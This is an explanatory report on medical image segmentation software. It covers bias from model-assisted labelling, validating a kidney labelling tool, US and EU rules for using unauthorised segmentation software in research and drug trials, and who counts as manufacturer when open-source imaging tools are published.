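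Scoring against the wrong reference, the model's labels, made the model look better and also changed the result of a check for age bias. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 2.7 Dice points against expert labels and was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Against the model's labels, the gap shrank to 0.6 points but became significant (p = 0.026), because scores within each group varied about a quarter as much.

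Nobody had edited the automatic labels in that experiment, so its figures are not an estimate for labels that a person has corrected. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) comes closer because it used semi-automatic labels. A model performed worse for younger patients, with a gap of 0.0559 when measured against those labels and 0.0399 when measured against the better, "gold-standard" labels, so the semi-automatic labels exaggerated the gap by 40%. The choice of labels distorted a fairness check in both studies, but in opposite directions, so a company can't correct for the problem with a fixed adjustment.

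In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three annotators corrected a model's masks of lesions on 16 photographs of the retina, and 90% of the lesions in their final masks came directly from the model. But one annotator added 20 haemorrhages, about doubling the model's count, while another added one and the third added none. Agreement between annotators was substantially higher than in an earlier round of drawing by hand, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the model's masks. That may be right, but two of the three annotators had not taken part in the earlier round, so the change of annotators may explain some of the difference.

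Radiotherapy researchers have seen the same rise in agreement and are more suspicious of it. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* found that physicians agreed more with each other, and with themselves, when they adjusted AI contours, and warned of automation bias. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* interprets similar findings for pelvic organs as a sign that people tend to follow the algorithm. Annotators who start from the same outline may agree because it is accurate or because they accept it uncritically, so their agreement is poor evidence that the outline is right.

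The reference standard also affects studies of annotators. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. An independent panel of radiologists considered 23 of the images impossible to classify. On the other 27, the classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%. This gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.178) and was smaller than the dataset's public labels had suggested. The students were novices making yes-or-no judgements, so the study is weak evidence about how radiologists edit outlines, but a company that wants to show that its labelling tool helps people should consider that public labels may overstate the benefit.

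For training data, starting from a model's proposed masks is often sensible, because it produces many more masks for the same money and an independent test can expose the resulting bias. The test data has no such further check, so experts should draw its masks without seeing a model's proposal, especially one from the model under test or a closely related model.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds data requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The system's provider, here the company that makes the planner, must meet these requirements.

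Article 10 requires the provider to govern how it prepares training, validation and test data, including annotation and labelling. (In the Act, "validation data" means data for tuning a model and checking it during development, not for validating a tool under ISO 13485.) The provider must state its assumptions about what the data represent, look for biases that could affect health and safety, and take suitable measures to prevent or reduce them. The Act's list of technical documentation also includes labelling procedures.

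The duty to state assumptions matters for kidney masks. The KiTS19 convention of labelling the whole hilum as kidney might suit a laboratory measuring organ volume, but it would be a poor choice for surgical planning software that has to show where the renal artery runs.

Datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The qualification matters because some edges have no exact position on a scan. Heller and colleagues point to partial volume averaging, in which a voxel containing two tissues shows a blend of them. A company can write down a rule for such voxels and measure how consistently annotators apply it, but it can't remove the uncertainty.

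The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 10 would not apply to them directly. Companies should check the current position before planning around these dates. The records are worth making anyway, because the FDA asks much the same questions and companies cannot reliably work out two years later who drew which mask.

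### Preparing to label 500 CT scans

The company has 500 abdominal CT scans. It assigns 400 from three hospitals to training and 100 from two other hospitals to the final test, because the FDA's draft says test data should generally come from different sites. It also checks that the kidney program's own model was not trained on any of the 100 test scans.

The company first writes a short statement that it will use the program only to draw, correct and export masks of kidneys and tumours for the planner's training and test sets. It then checks the supplier. The FDA accepts that auditing a software vendor on site may not be feasible, and an open-source project may have no premises to visit. The company can instead read the project's automated tests, list of known bugs and release history, and record what it finds.

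The company then locks the software version by saving the installer, the model's weights and the supporting libraries, recording a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for each, and turning off automatic updates. Recording the release number alone is not enough, because the weights may come as a separate download that changes without a new release. Without these steps, one model might produce the draft outlines for the first 200 scans and a different one those for the rest.

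Testing the program's geometry requires an object of known size and position, so the company builds an artificial scan that contains a box. The box measures 40 by 60 by 30 voxels, each 0.8 by 0.8 by 3 mm, and is off-centre in all three directions. It has 72,000 voxels and a volume of 138.2 ml. Scanners often produce overlapping slices, for example 5 mm thick but 3 mm apart. If the program multiplies by slice thickness instead of spacing, it will report 230.4 ml.

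The off-centre position reveals mirror errors. Sideways coordinates increase towards the patient's left in DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, but towards the right in NIfTI, a format common in research. A converter that gets this wrong can put the left kidney's mask on the right side of the body. The training software may accept the file without an error message, and a reviewer may miss the mistake at a quick glance because people have a kidney on each side.

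| Function | Check before labelling starts | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Opening scans | Load scans with a missing slice, uneven spacing and a tilted scanner | Distorted anatomy without a warning |
| Geometry | Compare the box's size and position with the known values | Wrong volume, mirrored or shifted mask |
| Export | Export masks, open them in a second program and compare every voxel | Lost voxels, kidney and tumour labels swapped |
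| Link to the scan | Compare the scan's identifier with the one stored in the mask file | A mask attached to another patient's scan |
| Filling between slices | Compare filled slices with hand-drawn ones | Tumour edges cut off |
| Saving | Close the program in mid-edit and reopen the case | An old mask in place of the corrected one |

When testing export, the company should require identical masks if both formats store voxels. Some formats, such as RTSTRUCT, store contours instead. Converting a mask to contours and back shifts some edge voxels, so the company should set a tolerance before testing these formats.

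The validation record then follows the FDA's list: the tool's intended use, the risk analysis, the tests and any problems they revealed, a conclusion on whether the tool is acceptable, and who did the work and when. The agency prefers the software's own logs to paper copies and screenshots. Electronic records required by the quality regulation generally must also meet 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's rules for trustworthy electronic records and signatures.

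The company writes an illustrated labelling protocol with rules for the hilum, cysts and blurred edges. Each annotator practises on the same ten scans, which are in neither the training set nor the test set, and must meet a preset standard before starting real work. For the training set, one annotator corrects the model's proposal and another checks the result. For the test set, three radiologists each outline every case independently, without a proposal from the model, and a fourth settles large disagreements.

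Labelling the test set takes less time than it may seem. At the speeds in Isensee and colleagues' test, drawing three sets of tumour masks by hand for 100 scans takes about 53 hours. Labelling the 400 training scans takes about 20 hours with the model, compared with 71 by hand. Outlining the kidneys and settling disagreements would add to all these times.

To measure bias in the training set, the company has a radiologist outline 40 of the 400 scans, chosen at random, without seeing the model's proposals. If the model-assisted outlines are consistently smaller than the radiologist's, the company revises the protocol and corrects the affected masks. It can also run other models on all 400 scans and send the cases with the greatest disagreement to an expert, much as *In search of truth* (2025) describes. That method finds outliers with little expert time but misses any mistake that all the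 models share.

For every scan, an audit trail should hold the original proposal, each saved version, the final mask, the program version, the names of the annotator and checker, the times, and the reason for any later change. If the kidney program lets users overwrite files without a trace, the company can store the masks on a server that keeps every version. *AI generated annotations for Breast, Brain, Liver, Lungs and Prostate cancer collections* (2024) shows a simple way to do part of this. The AI's masks and a radiologist's corrected versions are in separate folders, with a table that links them to the scans. A field in each DICOM file says "AUTOMATIC" for the AI's output and "SEMIAUTOMATIC" for a corrected mask. The field does not record how much the radiologist changed, so the original proposal is worth keeping too.

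If someone discovers an export bug after 300 scans have been labelled, the company can use the audit trail to find which masks have errors from it. If the fix requires a new version of the program, the company repeats the checks that the change affects before anyone labels more scans.

### When labelling drifts into care

Annotators work on real patients' scans, sometimes recent ones, so a labelling project can slide into patient care without anyone deciding that it should. These are the signs to watch for:

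- Someone copies a mask or a tumour volume into a patient's record, where the next doctor may treat it as a finding.
- A hospital sends scans of patients who are awaiting surgery and wants the masks back before the operation.
- Masks go to a surgeon's screen or a radiotherapy planning system as well as to the dataset.
- A doctor asks the annotators to measure a tumour again to see whether it has grown since last month.

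Any of these gives the output a role in treating an individual patient, which the company's validation for labelling does not cover. The company should stop returning results until it has worked out who is legally responsible for that use. A contract that forbids the hospital from using the masks in patient care helps only if the company's staff also refuse the requests.

The company needs a plan in case an annotator notices a tumour that the original radiology report does not mention, because keeping quiet would be indefensible. It can ask the hospital to have a radiologist read the scan again, without sending the mask or its measurements. The hospital then acts on its own radiologist's reading.

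## Using an unauthorised segmentation tool in research

A hospital can study patients with software that has neither FDA clearance nor a CE mark, but it may need permission from an ethics board, a regulator or both. What it needs depends mostly on what happens to the patients. Researchers could use the kidney program in four kinds of study:

- In a retrospective study, they run it on stored scans of patients who have finished treatment.
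- In a silent study, they run it on each new patient's scan but hide the mask from the doctors treating that patient.
- In a treatment study, a surgeon or radiotherapy team plans a patient's care with the mask.
- In a drug trial, they measure tumours with it to find out whether a drug works.

A "research use only" label on the program is only evidence of the developers' purpose, so it does not determine which approvals a study needs.

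### The US rules for investigational devices

The FDA's rules for testing devices on people are in 21 CFR part 812, reproduced in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980). They cover research on one or more human subjects to determine whether a device is safe or effective. Subjects are the people researchers use the device on, the people whose specimens they use it on, and the people in the comparison group. A study of whether tumour shape predicts survival does not test the kidney program, even if researchers used the program to measure the shapes.

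Most of the duties fall on the sponsor, the person or organisation that initiates the study. The program's developers do not become sponsors just because a hospital downloads their code. A surgeon who both initiates and runs a study is a "sponsor-investigator" and has the duties of both roles.

The sponsor first has to judge whether the device poses a significant risk. Software like the kidney program does if its use is of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease and it presents a potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. Any other device with that potential also counts. FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006) advises sponsors and ethics boards on making this judgement. Stanford University tells its researchers that the answer depends on the proposed use, so the same program can pose a significant risk in one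 study and not in another. It also warns them not to confuse "nonsignificant" with "minimal" risk.

For a significant-risk study, the sponsor must apply to the FDA for an investigational device exemption (IDE). The application includes a report of all earlier testing, an analysis of the added risks to subjects, and the consent forms. The study may start once the FDA approves the application, or 30 days after the FDA receives it if the agency has not objected. The sponsor also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American name for an ethics board that reviews research on people.

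The sponsor of a nonsignificant-risk study does not have to apply to the FDA for an investigational device exemption (IDE). The law treats the study as having an approved IDE if the sponsor labels the device, gets approval from an institutional review board, makes sure investigators obtain informed consent, monitors the study, keeps records, reports problems and does not promote the device.

The IRB therefore reviews both the ethics of the study and the sponsor's explanation of why the risk is not significant. If the board disagrees with that explanation, the sponsor cannot start without applying to the FDA. The FDA can also demand an application on its own initiative.

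The label must name the manufacturer, packer or distributor and carry a prescribed warning that the device is investigational and that federal law allows no other use of it. The label or accompanying material must also describe relevant hazards and precautions. For software, the start screen is a sensible place for the label. The sponsor and investigators may not claim that the device is safe or effective for the purpose under study, or charge more than is needed to recover costs. If the kidney program's developers sponsored a trial of surgical planning, they could not claim on their home page that the program makes surgery safer.

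An approved investigational device exemption (IDE) exempts the tool from 510(k) clearance and most of the FDA's manufacturing quality rules, but not from design and development controls where those apply. The sponsor should therefore lock the software version and test it before the study.

### The exemption for diagnostic devices

Part 812 exempts some studies of diagnostic devices almost entirely. The testing must meet four conditions:

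1. It is noninvasive.
2. It does not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk.
3. It does not by design or intention introduce energy into a subject.
4. Nobody uses the result as a diagnostic procedure without confirming it by another, medically established product or procedure.

The sponsor must also follow any applicable labelling requirements in 21 CFR 809.10(c), the rule that sets the meaning of "research use only" for laboratory tests. Despite that cross-reference, it is reasonable to apply the exemption to imaging software. The exemption uses the term "diagnostic device", and its definition of "noninvasive" covers how far an instrument may enter the ear or nose, which would be irrelevant if the exemption were only for laboratory tests.

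The kidney program meets the third condition when it processes scans that patients were having anyway. If the study adds a CT scan, it exposes patients to X-rays they would not otherwise receive, so relying on the exemption is risky for the sponsor. The exemption is also doubtful for a program that plans radiotherapy or surgery, because its purpose is to guide treatment, which makes it hard to call a diagnostic device.

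The separate FDA rules on ethics review and consent still apply under the exemption. Part 812 also generally exempts a cleared device that researchers use within its cleared indications. If an authorised product already outlines the organs a study needs, using it saves a lot of paperwork.

### Clinical investigations under the MDR

The MDR's term is "clinical investigation", which means a systematic investigation involving one or more human subjects to assess a device's safety or performance. Medical Device Coordination Group's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2023), a set of questions and answers, explains which articles apply to which study:

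| Study of a device | MDR provision |
|---|---|
| Collects data to support a CE mark | Article 62 and the articles that follow it, with an application to the national authority |
| Studies a CE-marked device within its intended purpose, as part of the manufacturer's follow-up, with extra procedures that are invasive or burdensome | Article 74(1), with notice to the authority at least 30 days before the start |
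| Studies a CE-marked device outside its intended purpose to support a new claim | Article 74(2), which applies the pre-market rules |
| Has some other aim, such as a purely academic question | Article 82, with a few minimum rules and whatever national law adds |

The kidney program has no CE mark, so the relevant articles are 62 and 82. Which one applies depends on why the sponsor is collecting the data. A company that wants to sell a planning product in Europe needs Article 62, while a university surgeon who only wants to publish can normally use Article 82. If it is unclear which article covers an early pilot study, the Medical Device Coordination Group recommends Article 62, which is good advice for a university that may license its software later.

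Under Article 62, the sponsor writes a clinical investigation plan (the protocol) and an investigator's brochure with enough safety and performance data to justify exposing people to the device. For class I devices and noninvasive devices in classes IIa and IIb, the study can generally start once the authority validates the application, unless national law requires more or an ethics committee gives a negative opinion. Studies of other devices need the authority's authorisation. The MDR leaves most details of ethics review to national law, so the procedure can differ in each country where a study runs.

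Retrospective studies are outside the definition of a clinical investigation. The Medical Device Coordination Group reasons that the patients were involved before the study began, so analysing their data cannot affect their care or add to their risk. Data from such a study can still support a CE mark as part of the clinical evaluation.

A study can also use a device without assessing it, as when researchers measure blood pressure in a drug trial. The blood pressure monitor is not an investigational device in that trial, but it must still comply with the MDR in the ordinary way. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that, for a program without a CE mark, the only option may be to design the study as a clinical investigation of the program too, perhaps with its performance as a secondary objective. A hospital may also be able to make the program for its own use under Article 5(5), which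 has its own conditions.

### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act has two research exclusions. One of them, Article 2(6), excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that a university builds for one laboratory study fits this well. The public release of the kidney program fits less well, because people also download it to plan operations. If the developers offer it for that purpose, research is not its sole purpose.

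Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in its marked-up text. A developer can therefore train a kidney model and test it on stored scans without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. (If the developer later sells it, the Act's data rules still reach back to how it prepared those scans.)

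Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A treatment study is clearly such a test. A silent study probably is too, since it runs on a hospital's scans as they arrive, though it poses much less risk to patients.

Article 60 of the AI Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing programme). The conditions include a testing plan, prior approval from a market surveillance authority, registration, and protections for vulnerable people. As adopted in 2024, Article 60 covered the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, while medical devices that need a notified body were mostly classed as high-risk under a different provision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60 to products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR. The extension took effect on 2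 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

It is unclear whether a sponsor now needs separate approvals under the MDR and the AI Act. The joint guidance announced by the European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), points towards a single process. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* (2025), it treats MDR clinical investigations as typically being real-world tests and reads Article 60's safeguards within the MDR's existing oversight. But the guidance is a year older than the amendment, and the amending regulation says only that the extension does not affect other EU or national law on real-world testing. An Article 60 approval therefore cannot replace the MDR's procedure, but it is less clear whether the MDR's procedure is always enough. Before recruiting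 anyone, a sponsor should ask the national authority whether it needs both approvals.

### The kidney program in four studies

The table applies to a program that has no authorisation in either place. "Ethics review" includes a decision by the board that a study does not need full review or does not need consent.

| Study | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Ethics review; normally no FDA application | No MDR clinical investigation; national ethics and data protection rules |
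| Silent | Ethics review; the diagnostic exemption usually fits | Ethics review; ask the authority whether Article 62 or 82 applies |
| Treatment | IRB approval, plus an IDE from the FDA if the risk is significant | Article 62 or 82, plus ethics review and the AI Act's real-world testing rules if the system is high-risk |
| Drug trial | Approvals for the drug trial; add the device route if volumes guide care or the trial tests the program | Drug trial authorisation; add a clinical investigation in the same cases |

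A retrospective study is easy to classify when it uses the program only to study tumours. If it compares the program's masks with expert outlines to support a 510(k), it tests the device, and lawyers could disagree about whether a person whose old scan is run through the program is a "subject". The sponsor rarely needs to settle that question, because the diagnostic exemption applies either way.

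The silent study is harder to classify under the MDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group excludes retrospective studies because they don't affect care or add risk, and the same is true of a silent study. But a silent study starts before the patients are scanned, and the MDR's definition of a clinical investigation does not mention added risk. If a hospital only copies routine scans to a research server, there is a decent case that the study falls outside the definition. If it recruits patients to test the program or gives them an extra scan, the sponsor should treat the study as a clinical investigation.

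In a treatment study, protocol details can change the American risk category. Suppose a surgeon first plans the partial nephrectomy from the CT scan as usual, then opens the mask, and may change the plan only after checking the difference on the scan. An IRB could reasonably accept that the added risk is not significant. If the surgeon instead takes the cutting line from the mask, an error of a few millimetres could leave cancer behind, and the sponsor should expect to need an IDE. The program is still a device if a clinician reviews its output, but that review can greatly affect the study's risk.

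The same reasoning applies to radiotherapy. Staff who correct every kidney contour before calculating the dose will catch many more errors than staff who treat the patient ten minutes after receiving a new contour. A sponsor cannot rely on review if the schedule leaves no time for it.

*Deep Learning Improves Speed and Accuracy of Prostate Gland Segmentations on Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Targeted Biopsy* (Soerensen, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of use. The Stanford team built ProGNet, a model that outlines the prostate on magnetic resonance images so that a urologist can combine them with live ultrasound and steer a biopsy needle. After testing it on stored scans, the team used it in the biopsies of 11 patients. Its mean Dice score against an expert was 0.93, compared with 0.90 for radiology technicians, and it took about 35 seconds per case instead of ten minutes.

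An institutional review board approved that study. Under part 812, a board's approval is enough without an FDA application only if the device does not pose a significant risk. ProGNet plausibly meets that condition, because a urologist can compare the outline with the scan before the first needle goes in. Testing the software on eleven patients can show that it works in a real clinic, but the sample is far too small to find the rare bad outline that misdirects a biopsy.

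Developers often want to improve a model while a study is running. In the United States, a sponsor with an IDE can make a developmental change and then notify the FDA within five working days, provided that credible information supports the change and it does not significantly change the device's design or basic operation. Larger changes need approval beforehand. In the EU, a change to the device is generally a substantial modification, and under Article 62 the sponsor has to notify the authority and normally wait 38 days before making the change. A retrained kidney segmentation model may produce different masks from the same scan, so it is usually better to finish the study with the original model.

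### A finding the care team has not seen

In a silent study, the program may mark a 2 cm lump in a kidney that was reported as normal. As in a labelling project, the researchers should then ask for a radiologist to reread the original scan. That reading is a medically established procedure, so the study still meets the fourth condition of the diagnostic exemption. The study does not meet that condition if the doctor books an operation based only on the mask.

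The protocol must state who looks at the masks and when. If the team opens them every three months, it may find a tumour that doctors could have treated three months earlier. The team can instead check the masks daily, or leave them unopened until the study ends and tell the ethics board and the patients that it will do so. Leaving them unopened is easier to defend when radiologists already read every scan.

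If the program wrongly marks a tumour on 3% of 1,000 scans and finds five tumours that radiologists missed, a radiologist checking its findings has to reread about 35 scans to help five patients. The extra work may well be worthwhile. But once the researchers pass on findings routinely, the study is no longer silent, because the program's findings affect patients' care, and the sponsor needs the approvals for a treatment study. The researchers should also flag those patients in the analysis, since the program has influenced their outcomes.

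### When the study ends but the surgeon keeps using the program

Approval for a treatment study covers only the patients in that study. Under part 812, an investigator may use the device only with subjects under the investigator's supervision, and must return it or dispose of it as the sponsor directs when the study ends. For software, this means removing it from the planning workstation. The hospital should keep the masks and the exact software version as study records, but store the software where staff cannot use it on new patients out of habit.

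The FDA allows some treatment outside a trial under a "treatment IDE". The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition with no comparable or satisfactory alternative, and the sponsor must be actively seeking marketing permission. Kidney cancer is serious enough, but surgeons planned partial nephrectomies from ordinary CT scans long before the software existed, so a satisfactory alternative exists. The sponsor also cannot extend the study to keep the software available, because the rules forbid unduly prolonging an investigation.

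In the EU, a clinical investigation ends with the last subject's last visit unless the investigation plan sets another date. For an Article 62 study, the sponsor then has 15 days to notify each country where the study ran that it has ended. If the researchers want to measure the remaining kidney with the same program two years after surgery, the plan should include that visit from the start. After the investigation ends, any use on new patients requires a CE mark or compliance with the separate rules for a hospital's own devices.

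### Tumour volume as a trial endpoint

Segmentation can supply a trial's endpoint, the result used to judge the treatment. *Tolvaptan in Patients with Autosomal Dominant Polycystic Kidney Disease* (Torres, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) used total kidney volume as the main endpoint in a trial of 1,445 people with an inherited disease that fills the kidneys with cysts. Kidney volume grew by 2.8% a year on the drug and 5.5% on placebo. A 3% error in the outlined volume from one scan to the next would have been as large as a year's difference between the groups.

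Random errors make a trial more expensive because it needs more patients. If true changes in tumour volume have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between patients, and the program adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance rises from 400 to 500. The trial then needs 25% more patients to have the same chance of detecting the drug's effect.

Errors that differ between the treatment groups are worse, because they can make a drug appear to have an effect it does not have. Some kidney cancer drugs reduce a tumour's blood supply, which makes it darker on a contrast CT scan. If the model draws smaller masks round darker tumours, the drug will seem to shrink tumours that have stayed the same size. Hiding the treatment groups from the people who read the scans does not prevent this, because the error comes from how the tumour looks on the scan.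 The sponsor should have experts outline tumours by hand on a sample of scans from each group and compare the model's errors between the groups.

When researchers use volumes only to compare groups after treatment, the program is probably not acting as a medical device, for the same reason as in a retrospective study. That changes if they use the volumes to decide whether a patient stays on the drug.

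Under RECIST, the usual criteria for measuring solid tumours in trials, the disease has progressed if the sum of the tumour diameters grows by at least 20% and at least 5 mm. For a single spherical tumour, a 20% increase in diameter is a 73% increase in volume (1.2³ = 1.728). Suppose a protocol stops treatment at 73% growth in volume, and a tumour grows from 30 to 45 ml, a 50% increase. If the program measures the first scan 10% too low and the second 10% too high, it reports 27 and 49.5 ml, an 83% increase, and the patient is wrongly taken off the drug. If it measures both scans 10% too low, the errors cancel out and it correctly reports 50% growth. A mid-trial update that changes the direction of the error is therefore more dangerous than a constant error of the same size.

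Taking a patient off an effective cancer drug, or keeping them on one that has failed, is a serious harm. A US sponsor should therefore treat the program as an investigational device in such a trial and expect to need an IDE. In the EU, the safest approach is to make the program's performance one of the trial's objectives and run a clinical investigation alongside the drug trial. There is no joint procedure, so the sponsor has to submit one application under the MDR and another under the EU's drug trial regulation, each complete in itself.

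In a cheaper design, radiologists measure diameters with an authorised viewer and use them to decide whether each patient stays on the drug, while the kidney program's volumes go only to the statisticians.

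## Publishing an open-source tool or model: who is the manufacturer

Neither US nor EU device law exempts software for being open source. The kidney program is not a device, and so has no legal manufacturer, while its developers offer it only for labelling and retrospective research. It becomes a device if they offer it for planning operations, whatever its licence. Deciding who is then responsible for it is harder, because dozens of people may have contributed code and others may have packaged, renamed or hosted the program.

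The copyright licence does not determine who the manufacturer is. It gives people permission to copy, change and share the code, whereas 510(k) clearance or a CE mark concerns supplying a device for a stated use. A company can have the right under copyright law to sell a modified kidney program and still break device law by selling it to surgeons.

### Who the law treats as the manufacturer

The US definition of a manufacturer is broader than the MDR's, which depends on whose name or trademark is on the device. The FDA's quality regulation, as published in the eCFR, defines a manufacturer as any person who "designs, manufactures, fabricates, assembles, or processes a finished device", regardless of price. A device counts as finished once it can function, even without packaging or a label.

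Under the registration rules in eCFR's *Definitions*, a firm also counts as a manufacturer if it commercially distributes a device that another firm built to its specifications, or if it changes a device's labelling on its way to the buyer. A company that rebrands the kidney program and sells it for surgery is therefore responsible under US law too.

The quality regulation does not apply to people who write software intended for others to build into a finished device, because that software counts as a component. The FDA still encourages component makers to consider the regulation.

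The United States also exempts some device makers from registering with the FDA. Under 21 CFR 807.65, in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, these include people who make devices "solely for use in research, teaching, or analysis" and do not introduce them into commercial distribution. Exempt makers also don't have to submit a 510(k), since that requirement applies only to people who must register. A program that its developers also promote for surgery does not meet the "solely" condition. The exemption covers only people located in the United States, so a university in Heidelberg cannot use it. A pure labelling tool doesn't need the exemption because it is not a device.

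"Commercial distribution" means distributing a device held or offered for sale, so a free download arguably doesn't count. Relying on that argument for a clinical tool would be unwise, because American courts have ruled that a product a doctor keeps for treating patients is "held for sale" under another part of the same Act.

Under a related labelling exemption, 21 CFR 801.125, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Medical devices for use in teaching, law enforcement, research, and analysis*, certain devices need no directions for use if they go to people doing research "not involving clinical use" and are used only for that research. But anyone can download the kidney program, so its developers could not show who had received it.

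### When free software is commercial in the EU

The MDR regulates the supply of devices "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supplier charges nothing. *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, explains that EU product law has used this wording for years. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, interprets commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Relevant factors include how regularly someone supplies the product and what they intend. A non-profit organisation can act commercially, but hobbyists who only occasionally supply a product generally do not.

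A university that releases a new version of the kidney program every three months is hardly an occasional supplier, but it may not be running a business either. The MDR has no provision on open-source software that would resolve this question.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity (recital 18, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 18*). Recital 20 adds that hosting software on an open repository does not in itself make it available on the market, as the German industry association OSADL notes in *Unterliegt FOSS den Anforderungen des CRA* (2026). A conference presentation, RIPE 89's *Commercial Definition of FOSS in CRA*, lists signs of commercial activity under the Act, such as charging for the product, charging more for support than it costs to provide,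 and intending to monetise the software.

These recitals support the view that a university doesn't act commercially merely by putting research code online. They give weaker support for treating a free surgical planner the same way, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to devices that the MDR covers and was written to address cybersecurity rather than patient safety. A university hospital that publishes such a planner, updates it regularly and trains surgeons to use it could reasonably argue that none of this is commercial, but a surgical tool is a bad test case for that argument.

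The same analogy helps identify who within a project is responsible. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, responsibility under the Commission's draft guidance on that Act depends on who publishes the project and controls it through governance and decisions, and technical permission to change the code is not enough. On that approach, a volunteer who fixes a bug in the kidney program's viewer would not be responsible for the whole program, but the university that decides what goes into each release might be.

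### From publishing code to advising a hospital

Publishing source code is usually the least risky thing a project does, especially if the code is a library that others have to build into something else. But much research software is in Python, where the source code is already a working program. According to University Hospital Basel's *TotalSegmentator*, the software outlines more than 100 structures on CT and magnetic resonance images, and users can install it with one command and run it with another. The developers of such a package can't plausibly call it mere text, and their README is as much evidence of its purpose as a printed manual.

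Trained weights are files of numbers that cannot outline a kidney until a program loads them, so on their own they look like a component. But developers often publish them with a short script that runs the model, which gives a user everything needed to make a mask. Developers also tend to add a model card, a summary of what the model does and how they tested it. A line on the card such as "supports surgical planning" is a statement of medical purpose, even if the card is on a different website from the code.

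An installer comes closest to a finished product, because a surgeon can open a patient's scan with it minutes after downloading it. The packager's statements can give the software a medical purpose, but packaging alone does not. OsiriX, which makes image viewers, offers TotalSegmentator as a plugin. In *TotalSegmentator*, OsiriX promises that the plugin will revolutionise radiologists' workflow, then warns that it has no FDA or CE certification and is not for primary diagnosis or patient care. A regulator would have to weigh the promise against the warning, but would be judging OsiriX's purpose rather than the Basel team's, because the Basel team wrote neither statement.

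With a hosted service, users upload scans to the developers' server and get masks back. Under Article 6 of the MDR, a device used commercially to provide an online diagnostic or therapeutic service to people in the EU must comply with the regulation, wherever the server is and even if the device has not been placed on the market. The operator also learns much more about its users than someone who publishes a download. If a radiotherapy department uploads new scans every weekday morning and asks for contours within the hour, the operator has good reason to think that the contours are for patients, and the FDA may use such knowledge as evidence of intended use.

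Selling support can make the supply of free software commercial, but it doesn't give the software a medical purpose. A university's labelling server is not a medical device, however much the university pays for its maintenance. A contract to correct a radiotherapy department's contours by the next morning, however, is both commercial and medical. If an unrelated company sells that contract for the kidney program, the company is making the promise, not the developers.

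Advice to hospitals varies most in how far it supports clinical use. A developer can tell a hospital's IT staff how the program numbers its slices without taking any position on clinical use. But a developer does take a position by helping a surgeon choose settings for tomorrow's operation, or by testing the program on the hospital's scanner to see whether it is good enough for patients. The developers can send the hospital their published test results without judging whether these are sufficient. If the hospital then decides on its own to use the program, the separate rules for hospitals determine its duties.

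### What open-source projects write about clinical use

3D Slicer most clearly separates its licence from regulatory status. Lawyers for Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital, drafted the licence in 2005. According to 3D Slicer, the hospital led a research consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health and wanted everyone's code to be compatible with commercial FDA-approved devices. The licence therefore resembles the permissive BSD licence, which lets a company build a product without publishing its own code. The project accepts no code under the GNU General Public License (GPL) or other "copyleft" licences, which can require a company to publish its code. Contributors also grant royalty-free rights to any patents they control that cover their code.

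The 3D Slicer licence also states that "CLINICAL APPLICATIONS ARE NEITHER RECOMMENDED NOR ADVISED". The project explains that this is a disclaimer, not a legal restriction, so it does not conflict with the invitation to companies in 3D Slicer's *Commercial Use*. *Commercial Use* also includes the notice "NOT FDA approved".

ITK-SNAP, a segmentation program from the University of Pennsylvania, is licensed under the GPL, according to its NITRC software directory entry, *ITK-SNAP*. A company may sell a medical device that contains modified ITK-SNAP code, but it generally has to offer its customers the source code of the combined program. The ITK-SNAP home page has no regulatory disclaimer, but this does not make the program a device, because the page presents it as a tool for segmenting structures in biomedical images and contains no claims about diagnosis or treatment.

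nnU-Net is a step further from patients, because it is software for training segmentation models, and TotalSegmentator relies heavily on it. Helmholtz's *nnU-Net* gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which is permissive and includes patent rights. If someone downstream sold a TotalSegmentator product for surgery, that seller's claims would not make nnU-Net's developers in Heidelberg responsible for it.

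TotalSegmentator shows that commercial supply and medical purpose are separate questions. University Hospital Basel makes the main model, which segments the kidneys among other structures, available for any use. Some other models, such as one for detailed heart chambers, require a licence, which is free for non-commercial users but which commercial users must negotiate. The README describes the software as "not a medical device" and not intended for clinical use. A company could therefore use the main model to segment kidneys in a commercial product without paying, but would still have to get that product authorised.

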